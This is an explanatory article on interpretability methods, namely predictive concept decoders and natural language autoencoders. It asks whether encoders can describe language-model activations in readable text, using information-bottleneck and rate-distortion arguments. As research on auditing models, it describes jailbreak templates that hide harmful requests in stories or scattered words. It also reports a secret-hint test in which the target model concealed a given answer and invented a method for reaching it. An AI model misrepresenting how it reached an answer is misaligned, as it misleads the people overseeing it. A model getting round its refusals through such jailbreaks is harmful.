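# Can a learned encoder summarise a large model state in readable form without losing what the decoder needs?

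## What it would mean for a summary to be enough

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of stages. Training sets the arithmetic at each stage, but nobody labels the numbers in between, and interpretability research tries to work out what they stand for. One family of methods uses two more networks. An encoder writes a description of the numbers, and a decoder has to do some task using only that description. If the decoder does well, the description must have contained the information the task required. If the description is also short and in ordinary language, a person can read it and learn something about the target model, which is the network under study. How often descriptions meet both conditions is an open question.

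A parent might type to a chatbot, "My daughter is allergic to peanuts. What can I bake for her class?" The language model behind the chatbot cuts this text into about fifteen tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model holds a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for each token and revises it in a series of layers, each of which also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. By the final question mark, activations in the middle layers probably reflect that the writer is a parent who wants baking ideas and whose child cannot eat peanuts, because a sensible reply depends on all of that.

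The model state is all of these numbers together, at every layer and every token, and it gets large quickly. Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 28 layers, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). *Reviser* (2026), a paper on writing text with cursor actions, lists the width of each activation as 3,584 numbers. So fifteen tokens produce 420 activations, or about 1.5 million numbers, counting only what each layer passes on.

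Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an activation contains the fact that a message mentions an allergy. The simplest tool is a linear probe. The researcher collects activations from a few thousand messages, half of which mention an allergy, and fits a list of weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive when the activation $h$ belongs to an allergy message and negative otherwise. If this works on new messages, the fact was in the activation, in a form that a weighted sum can detect. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that such a simple operation presumably has little capacity to add information that wasn't in the activation. They also note that a probe may miss information that the network stores in a nonlinear form. The larger drawback is that the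 researcher has to think of the question before fitting the probe.

An encoder describes an activation without being given a question about it. From the activation at the question mark, it might produce "A parent wants baking ideas for a school class; no peanuts." The decoder receives only that sentence. In some systems, it uses the sentence to answer questions about what the target model will do. In a natural language autoencoder, the kind of system that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built at the AI company Anthropic, it turns the sentence back into the activation, and training rewards the encoder and decoder for a close match. Either way, the text is a bottleneck. The decoder can guess from what messages are generally like, but it can get information specific to this message only from the text.

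### Three conditions and the window they leave

Calling a description "enough" runs together three separate demands.

The description has to be sufficient, meaning that the decoder reaches a standard on its task that was set in advance. Suppose the task is to predict whether the chatbot will suggest peanut butter cookies. The description "A parent asks for baking ideas for a school class" is true, clear and short, but it is insufficient because it omits the one fact that determines the answer.

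A person must also be able to read the summary in the time available. The raw activation is sufficient for any task that concerns only that activation, but reading it aloud at one number a second would take an hour, and the listener would understand it no better afterwards. How long a summary can be depends on the task. An auditor with an hour for sixty activations has a minute for each, which is enough to read roughly 200 words at an ordinary speed but leaves no time to check them against anything.

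Finally, the words have to mean the same thing to the person as they do to the decoder. Encoder and decoder usually learn together, and they can end up using "a cheerful parent" to mark an allergy and "a busy parent" to mark none. The decoder then predicts perfectly, but the person reads only a remark about somebody's mood. Checking the remark against the message won't reveal the problem, since the parent may really be cheerful. A better test is to reword the description while keeping its plain sense ("a parent in good spirits") and see whether the decoder's score falls. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran tests of this kind, with paraphrases, reordered points and translations into French.

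These conditions define a window of workable lengths, from $L_{\min}$ to $L_{\max}$. $L_{\min}$ is the shortest length at which descriptions that mean what they say bring the decoder up to standard. $L_{\max}$ is the greatest length at which a person can follow and check a description in the time available. If $L_{\min}$ is greater than $L_{\max}$, no length works.

A harder task, or a longer list of tasks, raises $L_{\min}$. More activations per hour lower $L_{\max}$, and so does difficult or technical wording, because it takes longer to check. The words "plainly meant" in the definition of $L_{\min}$ exclude private codes, in which a single word such as "cheerful" or "busy" conveys the information the decoder needs. A plot of the decoder's score against description length would count such codes as successes. Unless the experimenter has ruled them out, the length at which the score becomes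 acceptable is only a lower bound on the true $L_{\min}$, and the window may look wider than it is.

### Needed for what? The information bottleneck

Information theory has a precise way to say that a summary keeps what matters and drops the rest. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, considered a signal $X$, a compressed version of it, here written $Z$, and a second variable $Y$ that settles what counts as relevant. For a readable encoder, $X$ is the model state or some part of it, $Z$ is the description, and $Y$ is whatever the decoder has to get right. The best encoder in their sense is the one that minimises

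$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average number of bits by which learning $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question with even odds. If half of all messages mention an allergy and the description always shows whether a message does, the description holds one bit about the allergy. If $A$ and $B$ are independent, their mutual information is zero.

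The encoder should keep $I(X;Z)$, the amount of detail about the state that the description pins down, small while keeping $I(Z;Y)$, the amount the description reveals about the decoder's target, large. The number $\beta$ sets the weight on $I(Z;Y)$ relative to $I(X;Z)$. At $\beta = 0$, only $I(X;Z)$ counts, so the best encoder gives every state the same description. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the description becomes arbitrarily detailed about whatever helps predict the target. In between, a detail is worth including when $\beta$ times the information it adds about the target exceeds the information it adds about the state. In the cookie prediction, suppose the answer depends only on the allergy. Reporting the allergy adds one bit to both quantities, so it is worth including at any $\beta$ above 1. Reporting that the child is a daughter and not a son also adds about a bit to $I(X;Z)$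 but nothing to $I(Z;Y)$, so an optimal description omits it at every $\beta$.

The description $Z$ depends on $Y$ only through the original $X$, so $I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Y)$. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, explains that a compressed signal cannot convey more than the original. The description is strictly sufficient when the two sides of the inequality are equal. The review adds that most probability distributions have no exact smallest sufficient summary, which is why Tishby and colleagues settled for a trade-off. How much relevant information is lost depends on the capacity allowed. For Gaussian signals (the bell curve in many dimensions), *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) describes the expected pattern, in which the best encoder retains more of this information when it has more capacity.

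What counts as relevant in this scheme depends on $Y$. Tishby and colleagues use recorded speech as their example. If the aim is to recover the words, a transcript loses nothing relevant, although it holds orders of magnitude less information than the sound wave. If the aim is to identify the speaker, $Y$ is different, and the task requires most of what the transcript leaves out. The same is true of the parent's message. A decoder that predicts peanut butter cookies needs one bit. A decoder that must name the recipe in the reply needs more, including the class, the baking and probably the child's age. The amount of information in the activation that matters is therefore undefined until someone specifies the task, and an encoder that writes its summary before the question is known has to allow for every question that might be asked.

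The solution to the minimisation makes the dependence explicit. Tishby and colleagues show that the optimal encoder assigns a state $x$ to a description $z$ with probability

$$p(z \mid x) \;\propto\; p(z)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid z)\,]\big).$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the best prediction about $Y$ from the full state, $p(y \mid z)$ is the best prediction from the description, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two predictions are. States that lead to the same prediction can share a description without loss, however different they are in other ways. For example, a message about peanuts and cupcakes can share a description with one about peanuts and a birthday cake if the only thing to predict is whether the answer will mention peanuts. Tishby and colleagues derived this measure of difference from the minimisation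 rather than choosing it in advance.

The scheme fails when the decoder's task is to rebuild the activation itself. $Y$ is then $X$, so the two mutual informations are equal and the objective reduces to $(1-\beta)\,I(X;Z)$. The best description is empty when $\beta$ is below 1 and has no limit on its detail when $\beta$ is above 1. A rebuilding task therefore needs a definition of "near enough", which the older rate-distortion theory provides.

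### How near is near enough: rate-distortion and FVE

Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon, starts from a distortion function $d(x,z)$, a penalty for letting $z$ stand in for $x$. The rate-distortion function is the least information a description can carry while keeping the average penalty at or below $D$:

$$R(D) = \min_{p(z \mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(x,z)] \le D} I(X;Z).$$

The formula gives the fewest bits about $X$ that an encoder can carry while keeping its average penalty at or below $D$. A stricter $D$ can raise this number but never lower it. Tishby and colleagues introduced $Y$ because this theory requires someone to choose $d$, and they saw that an arbitrary choice of $d$ amounts to an arbitrary choice of which features matter.

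For natural language autoencoders the choice is squared distance. Write $h$ for an activation, $\hat h$ for the version that the decoder rebuilds from the text, and $\bar h$ for the average activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1 and then report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}.$$

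The numerator is the average squared error of the rebuilt activation. The denominator is the same error for a decoder that ignores the text and always outputs the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction does no better than that default, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. Squared error makes these reconstructions look slightly better than distance does. At an FVE of 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the default, and the square root of 0.3 is about 0.55, so the rebuilt vector is typically still more than half as far from the true one as the average would be.

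Neither theory requires descriptions to be readable. Any encoder's descriptions could be swapped one-to-one for different ones, so that "no peanuts" becomes "rain in Lisbon". If a new decoder were fitted to the swapped descriptions, every mutual information in the bottleneck objective and every reconstruction would stay the same, though a person could read only the original system. "Relevance" in this literature is a statistical quantity. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) remarks that the use of mutual information here seems to rest on an intuition that it is a natural way to approach questions of meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that nothing in their training objective requires the text to be human-readable or to bear any relation in meaning to the activation. Readability has to come from somewhere else, such as the starting point of training or a penalty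 for straying from ordinary language.

The theories also count the bits a text holds about the state, whereas a reader's effort depends on the number of words. A rambling paragraph may hold ten bits about the state, and a dense string of symbols of the same length may hold a thousand. But a text can never hold more bits about the state than it contains in total, so that total sets an upper limit.

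### What fits in 150 tokens

Runs of Anthropic's published training code on Qwen2.5-7B, with each description capped at 150 tokens, reach an FVE of about 0.70. The card for the released encoder, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, gives 0.752 for the output of block 20, but that figure comes from the training set, so it may be somewhat high. How much information does a score of 0.7 require, and can 150 tokens hold that much?

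How much information a summary can hold depends on the size of the vocabulary. *Reviser* gives 152,064 entries, while the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* counts 151,643 regular tokens and 22 control tokens. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), on the previous generation of the model, attributes this kind of gap to distributed training, which makes the effective size of the embedding table larger than the number of tokens. Choosing one entry out of 152,064 takes $\log_2 152{,}064 \approx 17.2$ bits, so 150 tokens hold at most about 2,580 bits. Using the smaller count lowers the total by less than one bit. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) also gives the width of 3,584, for a 7B model whose architecture comes directly from Qwen2.5.

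Now the demand. Suppose that activations were Gaussian, with their variance spread evenly over all 3,584 dimensions. For that case the rate-distortion function has a simple standard form. Each dimension costs half of $\log_2(\sigma^2/D)$ bits, where $\sigma^2$ is its variance and $D$ the squared error allowed in it. The ratio $D/\sigma^2$ is just $1 - \mathrm{FVE}$, so the total is

$$\frac{3{,}584}{2}\,\log_2\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{FVE}}.$$

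At an FVE of 0.7 this is $1{,}792 \times \log_2(1/0.3)$, or about 3,110 bits. The text can hold only 2,580 bits, so even if it used all of them, the best possible FVE would be about 0.63.

| FVE | Bits required, evenly spread Gaussian | Tokens at the 17.2-bit ceiling | Tokens at 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,790 | 104 | 448 |
| 0.6 | 2,370 | 138 | 592 |
| 0.7 | 3,110 | 181 | 778 |
| 0.8 | 4,160 | 242 | 1,040 |
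| 0.9 | 5,950 | 346 | 1,488 |
| 0.99 | 11,900 | 692 | 2,976 |
| 0.999 | 17,900 | 1,037 | 4,465 |

Since working systems do reach about 0.7 at this length, the supposition must be wrong. Real activations are more compressible than an evenly spread Gaussian. (Scaling each vector to length 1 removes one degree of freedom out of 3,584, which is far too little to close the gap.)

The ceiling of 0.63 is close enough to the measured 0.70 that a generous measurement might explain the gap. But the ceiling is unrealistic, because a text that used all 17.2 bits per token would be a random draw from the vocabulary, mixing Chinese characters, code fragments and half-words. Ordinary English is predictable, so it carries far fewer bits. Suppose that a reader who knows the language well faces the equivalent of 16 equally likely continuations at each token. This illustrative figure gives 4 bits per token,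 or 600 bits for the whole description. On an evenly spread Gaussian, 600 bits give an FVE of about 0.21, which is too far below 0.70 for a quirk of measurement to explain the difference.

For a given total variance, an evenly spread Gaussian is the hardest distribution to encode under squared error, so any departure from it makes activations easier to compress. Activations may cluster, and their variance may be concentrated in relatively few directions. If 500 directions shared 90% of the variance equally and the other 3,084 shared the remaining 10%, the most compact encoding with an FVE of 0.7 would use about 540 bits on the 500 and none on the rest. That would fit in 150 tokens of fairly normal English. The numbers are invented, and Qwen2.5-7B may look quite different, but the example shows that a readable paragraph could in principle score 0.7.

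In the table's evenly spread case, each halving of the remaining error takes another 1,792 bits, which is 104 more tokens at the ceiling or 448 more at 4 bits each. When variance is concentrated, the first halvings take fewer bits, but the number rises as more directions have to be encoded. At a fixed length, an encoder can only score higher by packing more bits into each token, which makes the text less predictable and usually harder to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the writing in their descriptions got steadily worse over training while the FVE rose. They attributed this to the lack of any reward for good writing, but the need for more bits per token is another reason to expect it.

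### The blind spot in FVE

In the invented example, the most efficient encoder left out 3,084 directions entirely. This is optimal under squared error, which weights a direction only by its variance, regardless of whether it holds anything a person would want to know.

In the allergy example, the activation could store the fact along a single direction, as $+a$ when there is an allergy and $-a$ when there is none. A linear probe could then read it without error. If the two cases are equally common and nothing else varies along that direction, the variance there is $a^2$. Suppose this is 0.1% of the total, and a decoder rebuilds everything else perfectly but puts 0, the average of $+a$ and $-a$, in that direction. The squared error is then 0.1% of the variance, so the FVE is 0.999, far higher than any natural language autoencoder has reached. Yet the fact is completely lost, and the same probe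 does no better than chance on the rebuilt activation.

The allergy's 0.1% share of the variance is more than three times the average of 0.028% across 3,584 dimensions. At an FVE of 0.7, the missing 30% has room for 300 independent facts of this size. The encoder that uses the fewest bits for a given squared error drops the low-variance directions first. In the invented example, any direction with less than 0.04% of the variance gets no bits. But variance is a poor guide to importance, because a later layer can amplify a weak signal until it determines the output.

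A description can also have a low FVE and still be sufficient. A description containing only "peanut allergy" gives the decoder one bit, from which it can rebuild 0.1% of the variance. Its FVE of 0.001 counts as near-total failure, but the description is completely sufficient for predicting the cookies. Auditors often look for a single fact like this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested without mentioning it. Such a suspicion is close to a yes/no fact, and no one knows in advance what share of the variance it takes up.

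In bottleneck terms, FVE measures sufficiency for one particular $Y$, the activation itself, under squared error. A good FVE supports a conclusion about another task only if someone has tested that task. This is easy for a fact on a known list, because one can fit a probe to the original activations, run it on the rebuilt ones, and compare its accuracy on the two. But like other tests that use probes, this one covers only facts that somebody already thought to ask about.

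## Predictive concept decoders: a state as a short list of concepts

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to predict the text that comes next, and then to answer questions about the target model's behaviour, rather than to rebuild the activation. This changes which facts are worth describing. Information about an allergy might account for only 0.1% of an activation's variance, and so hardly affect squared error, but it may determine what the next sentence says. Training the decoder on prediction therefore favours an encoder that includes it. For each token, the encoder describes the activation as a list of 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768.

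### From activation to answer

The target model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta whose activations are vectors of 4,096 numbers. The encoder applies 32,768 linear probes at once to each token's activation at layer 15, one for each concept in the dictionary. Each probe's output is the score for its concept. Training, rather than a researcher, determined what each probe detects.

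The encoder keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Every concept also has a second learned vector. The encoder multiplies the second vectors of the 16 surviving concepts by their scores and adds them up:

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ hold the probe weights and offsets, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ holds the second vectors. The decoder is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trainable weights. It receives one $a'$ per token, where word vectors would normally enter, followed by a question in plain text.

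The encoder selects the 16 concepts without access to the question, and the decoder cannot use the original activations. The parent's allergy is therefore included only if it is useful across many possible questions.

In the first of two training stages, Huang and colleagues split passages of web text into three consecutive stretches of 16 tokens each. The target model processes the first two stretches, the encoder compresses its activations on the second, and the decoder predicts the third, token by token, without seeing the text of the first two. This stage needs no labels, so the amount of text it can use is limited only by computing power. In bottleneck terms, $Y$ is the third stretch. Because its tokens were written by the web page's author, they are only a stand-in for the target model's own behaviour. Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match the target model's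 predictions, but the results were slightly worse.

In the second stage, they froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions. They used SynthSys, a collection of conversations in which the target model has assumed something about the user, such as their employment or marital status. It includes only conversations where the model's answers to several questions fit the assumption. Half of the training examples were still web text, so that the decoder would retain more of what it learned in the first stage.

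### The size of the bottleneck

The number of ways to choose 16 concepts out of 32,768 sets a ceiling on what the choice can convey:

$$\log_2 \binom{32{,}768}{16} \approx 196 \text{ bits per token}.$$

The true figure is lower, because some concepts are common and many occur together. A natural language autoencoder could fit 196 bits into about 11 tokens at the maximum of 17.2 bits per token, or into 49 tokens of English at 4 bits per token. So the list for one token holds about as much information as a fairly long sentence.

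The scores also carry information. The TopK step keeps the 16 highest scores unchanged and removes the rest, so the decoder gets the strength of each concept as well as its identity. If the decoder could distinguish 16 levels of strength, the scores would add 4 bits per concept, or 64 in all. If the system stored each strength as a 16-bit number, the strengths could in principle hold up to 256 bits, which is more than the choice of concepts holds.

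The labels can take a person a long time to read. In the examples that Huang and colleagues print, a typical label is about 10 to 25 words long. At 15 words each, 16 labels come to 240 words, and the auditor who had a minute per activation could read about 200. The parent's fifteen-token message would produce 240 labels, which would take roughly 18 minutes to read. In practice, a person would read only the labels that seem relevant to the decoder's answer. That is quicker, but it makes it easy to find support for an answer and miss evidence against it.

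### Concepts that die, and scores that level off

The encoder's design comes from the sparse autoencoder, the standard tool for splitting activations into parts that people can name. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) explains that a language model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features overlap and a single activation value rarely means anything on its own. A sparse autoencoder has a dictionary with many more entries than the activation has dimensions. Its encoder turns on a few of these entries, called features, and its decoder adds up their vectors to rebuild the activation. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) set the number of active features directly by keeping only the $k$ most active ones.

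They also had to deal with dead features, which stop turning on during training, and Huang and colleagues met the same problem. In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts died. This hardly changes the maximum information the list can carry, since choosing 16 concepts from the remaining two thirds of the dictionary still takes about 186 bits. But the remaining concepts have to represent a wider range of information, and the inactive ones tend to be harder to interpret. The remedy is an auxiliary loss, an extra term in the training objective. For each activation, it finds the 500 concepts closest to turning on among those inactive for the last million tokens, and moves their directions slightly towards the activation. This kept more than 90% of concepts in use.

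Huang and colleagues then measured whether people could make sense of the dictionary. An automated pipeline labelled each concept from the passages where it was most active, and a second model used only the label to predict where the concept would be active in new passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity, averaged over 400 random concepts. They measured coverage separately, by checking how well the best single concept could separate, for example, married users from divorced ones.

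Without the auxiliary loss, the label score stalled and coverage fell between 36 and 72 million tokens. With it, both rose with more data, then began to level off past about 100 million. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same text did worse at first, but with 50 active features they overtook the concept decoder as the data grew. To find the cause, Huang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders to preserve the target model's predictions instead of its activations, and these levelled off too. They suggest that prediction may be too easy an objective. This is plausible because the encoder has little left to learn once the list covers what the next few words depend on, whereas squared error always leaves more variance to explain.

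### What the decoder could answer

Huang and colleagues trained the decoder on 78 of the 80 user attributes in SynthSys and tested it on the other two, gender and age. They compared it with LatentQA, a similar decoder that receives the full activations. With 36 million or more tokens of pretraining, the two were about equally accurate, so 16 concepts per token were nearly sufficient for this task. The decoder did poorly when the encoder came from a sparse autoencoder instead, so the concepts had to develop together with the decoder.

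Jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse, were harder. Huang and colleagues applied three known templates to 50 harmful actions and kept the prompts that worked. The decoder received activations from the prompt alone and was asked what the assistant was thinking about. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judged whether the answer named the harmful action in full. On a template called Dream, which hides the request in a story about a student's dream, the decoder succeeded 50% of the time. Every other method, including asking the target model, succeeded less than 30% of the time. These scores probably overstate the performance of all the methods, because each got the best of three question wordings for each template.

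A second template, 3 Words, splits the action into separate words and scatters them through a role-playing game. Removing the bottleneck at test time more than tripled the success rate here, even though the decoder had never trained on inputs without it. The activations therefore held information that the decoder could use but the list of concepts left out. For this task, 16 concepts per token fell short of $L_{\min}$, at least with this encoder. Allowing 32 concepts raised success on the jailbreaks, but 64 sometimes lowered it, probably because the inputs had become too unlike those in training.

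In the secret-hint test, the target model had to name a specific prime number, such as the 9,950th, which it couldn't do unaided. The prompt gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut" and told it to pretend it had worked the number out. When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, the model usually made up a clever method. The decoder without its bottleneck revealed the hint most often, with LatentQA close behind. The decoder limited to 16 concepts began to succeed only when pretraining reached 72 million tokens.

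The comparison with the target model is a little unfair, since the model was following its instructions when it hid the hint. A more basic problem is that a decoder would pass this test if it had merely recovered the wording of the prompt, which an auditor can read without a decoder. The decoder's sample answers repeat the phrase "top-secret shortcut" and even the advice to pretend. Recovering the prompt could also be enough to pass the Dream test, since the prompt there spells out the action.

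The fourth test avoids this. For each of 58 concepts, such as oceans or betrayal, Huang and colleagues computed the difference in activations between a passage about the concept and a similar passage about something else. They added this difference to the target model's activations while it processed the message "Hi." The message had nothing to do with the concept, so the decoder could get it only from the activations. The decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or the target model did, although it had never trained on altered activations. With more pretraining, the version with 16 concepts caught up with the version without a bottleneck. This test is the best evidence that the list conveys something about the state itself.

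Huang and colleagues also checked whether a person reading the labels could have found the implanted concept. They took the 16 dictionary entries closest to each implanted vector and had GPT-5-mini judge whether their labels were related to the concept. Usually at least one was. For oceans, one label mentioned "The Sea", but for betrayal, one concerned the words "functionality" and "features". A sparse autoencoder's dictionary had worked badly for the decoder in the user-attribute test, but its labels were directly relevant more often here, which made it better for a human reader.

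### The decoder gets vectors, the reader gets labels

The system does not use a concept's label, which the pipeline wrote after training. The decoder works from the concept's learned vector and its strength, so a wrong or vague label does not affect it.

In one of the printed examples, a user asks about warning signs of hormonal imbalances, and a system message implies that the user is male. The decoder has to identify which gender the assistant is assuming. The concepts that Huang and colleagues list as relevant have labels about the name "Luis" and the token "Jeff". Neither name is in the conversation, so the labels are false if taken literally. A reader can guess that these concepts have something to do with men, but the labels don't mention men.

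Researchers have studied the same problem, which they call leakage, in concept bottleneck models. These models predict a set of named concepts from an input and make their decision from those concepts alone. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that stored the name of a basketball team in its concept "young" because this helped it predict "male". Leakage doesn't reduce accuracy, so it is hard to notice. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) finds that graded concept values allow leakage, and that a model avoids it by learning its concepts separately from the task and passing them on as yes or no. Predictive concept decoders don't learn their concepts separately or pass them on as yes or no.

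*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) directly tests how much information labels lose. Paulo and Belrose worked on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They started with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. It had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time, and a language model wrote a one-sentence label for each feature. They then replaced the transcoder's encoder with Llama 3 8B, which read each label together with the text and rated from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be. They rescaled the ratings to match the usual spread of activity, kept the top 32, and fed the result back into Pythia.

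Pythia's prediction error was about the same as when the researchers replaced the layer's output with zeros. If the labels had captured what the features respond to, Pythia would have worked about as well as with the original transcoder. The researchers got similar results with a sparse autoencoder. A variant with a different rescaling beat the zeros, but Paulo and Belrose concluded that the labels were nowhere near specific enough. Inactive features were correctly identified as inactive only about 80% of the time. With 32,768 features, of which only 32 are really active, that means about 6,500 inactive features are wrongly marked as active. Even 99% accuracy would leave about 330.

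In a blog post, EleutherAI tested feature labels on Google's Gemma 2 9B, using a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features, about 50 of them active at once. Using the labels, a predictor model with 8 billion parameters correctly identified 42% of the active features and about 90% of the inactive ones, well below the 99.9% of inactive features needed for coherent text. A predictor with 70 billion parameters raised the 42% only to 44%. Even when the predictor had to rate only how strongly active features fired, its ratings had a correlation of about 0.2 with the true values.

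A concept decoder's list is easier to read in one respect, because the encoder has already picked out the active concepts. The labels also work better for strongly active features, which are the ones a top-16 list keeps. But a vague label still loses most of the information the encoder found. Each concept in the dictionary is active for one token in 2,048 on average, so its presence gives the decoder about 11 bits. If the label would fit one token in ten, as the 90% figure suggests, it gives a reader about 3.3 bits. The 90% figure comes from a different model and a different set of labels, so this is only a rough estimate of the loss.

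The loss matters most when people use the labels to check the decoder. Huang and colleagues gave the target model 50 harmful requests, which it refused, usually citing the user's safety. When they asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, about half of its answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, a highly active concept had a label that mentioned legal contexts, and they count this as independent support for the decoder's answers. But the label begins with "tokens like '.'", and a request such as "Give me instructions to build a bomb." ends in a full stop, so the concept may respond mainly to punctuation. Measuring how often it is active on harmless requests that end the same way would help test this.

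The evidence is stronger for the paper's other example, in which the target model often judges 9.11 to be greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers, and date-related concepts were active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work at Transluce, the organisation behind the concept decoder, had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error. The labels therefore agree with an experiment on the model itself, whereas the refusal example has no such experiment to support it.

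### Better labels, or meanings fixed in advance

Careless labelling doesn't seem to be the main cause of the loss. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the pipeline behind the concept decoder's labels and reports that, on automated measures, the pipeline's output is similar in quality to a human expert's. EleutherAI likewise found that language models and people write similar labels. Paulo and Belrose propose writing sharper labels by contrasting a feature with its near neighbours. These would probably be longer, though, and a list of 16 already takes an auditor more than the minute available.

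Words can be sufficient when what they describe is simple enough. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), 200-word descriptions were enough to rebuild small models that scored 100% on hidden tests of algorithmic tasks. But those models' weights were written directly by code, while Llama's come from training, which puts no such limit on how complicated a concept can be.

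Another approach is to fix each concept's meaning before training. The label is then accurate by design, as long as no other information leaks into the concept's value, but the concepts may not cover what the task needs. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that image models with predefined concepts often do much worse than ordinary ones once researchers control for leakage. The language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has known concepts built into its architecture, but it still needs a set of unknown concepts and a residual channel for whatever the known ones miss.

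Huang and colleagues describe their decoder as a very rough proxy for a human reader. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post by one of the paper's authors, considers replacing the decoder with a person, so that training would directly reward concepts that help people. That would require human answers for millions of training examples, so the post suggests using a language model to approximate the person. A natural language autoencoder makes the decoder somewhat more like a human reader with less effort, by giving it the same English words that a person reads.

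## Natural language autoencoders: an activation as a paragraph of English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has an encoder, the verbalizer, that writes a few short paragraphs about one activation, and a decoder, the reconstructor, that turns them back into a vector. Because the encoding is already text, it needs no separate labels that could be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026, with NLAs for three of Anthropic's models (Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) and for several open models.

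### From an activation to text and back

Both halves of the autoencoder have the same architecture as the target model. A language model normally first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token of its input. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector in four or five snippets of text, with a placeholder token where the vector should go. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes its description one token at a time.

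The choice of constant makes a noticeable difference. In the open models, the constant makes the activation much larger than an ordinary embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a large vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers almost unchanged and reaches the later layers, whose weights can use it. Their rule of thumb is to scale the activation to about the 75th percentile of activation lengths at its layer.

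The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, which is about two-thirds of the way through in the three Claude models. It processes the description inside a second fixed prompt. A learned affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a fixed vector) converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

This design gives the reconstructor an advantage, because its layers began as copies of the target model's first layers, which computed the original activation from the parent's message. A description that puts the reconstructor's layers into a similar state will score well. Text that resembles the parent's message may do that without explaining anything about how the model interpreted it.

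### A start from Claude's guesses

Plain copies of the target model did not work. The verbalizer had never been given a middle-layer activation in place of an embedding, so it wrote nonsense, and training was unstable. The researchers therefore began with supervised training. They cut passages off at random points, recorded the target model's activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

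Claude never had access to the activations. It was told to imagine a language model reading the passage and to list the four or five features most useful for predicting what comes next. One passage, about the arrest of Korean officials in 1519, broke off in the middle of the words "Annals of the Joseon". Claude's summary mentioned the unfinished name, the formal style of the chronicle and the cabinet meeting the narrative had just reached.

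These are sensible guesses about what a model might represent, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the guesses introduce unknown biases. To limit these biases, they mainly used ordinary text rather than conversations with an assistant, where Claude might have second-guessed what the assistant was thinking. After this stage the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4, about half of the 0.6 to 0.8 that the finished systems reach. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* examines whether the summaries have to be true for this to work, by training from implausible ones.

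### Regression for one half, reinforcement learning for the other

The main stage of training needs no summaries. It minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is an activation scaled to length 1, $V$ is the verbalizer, $z$ is a description that it writes, and $R(z)$ is the vector that the reconstructor produces from $z$.

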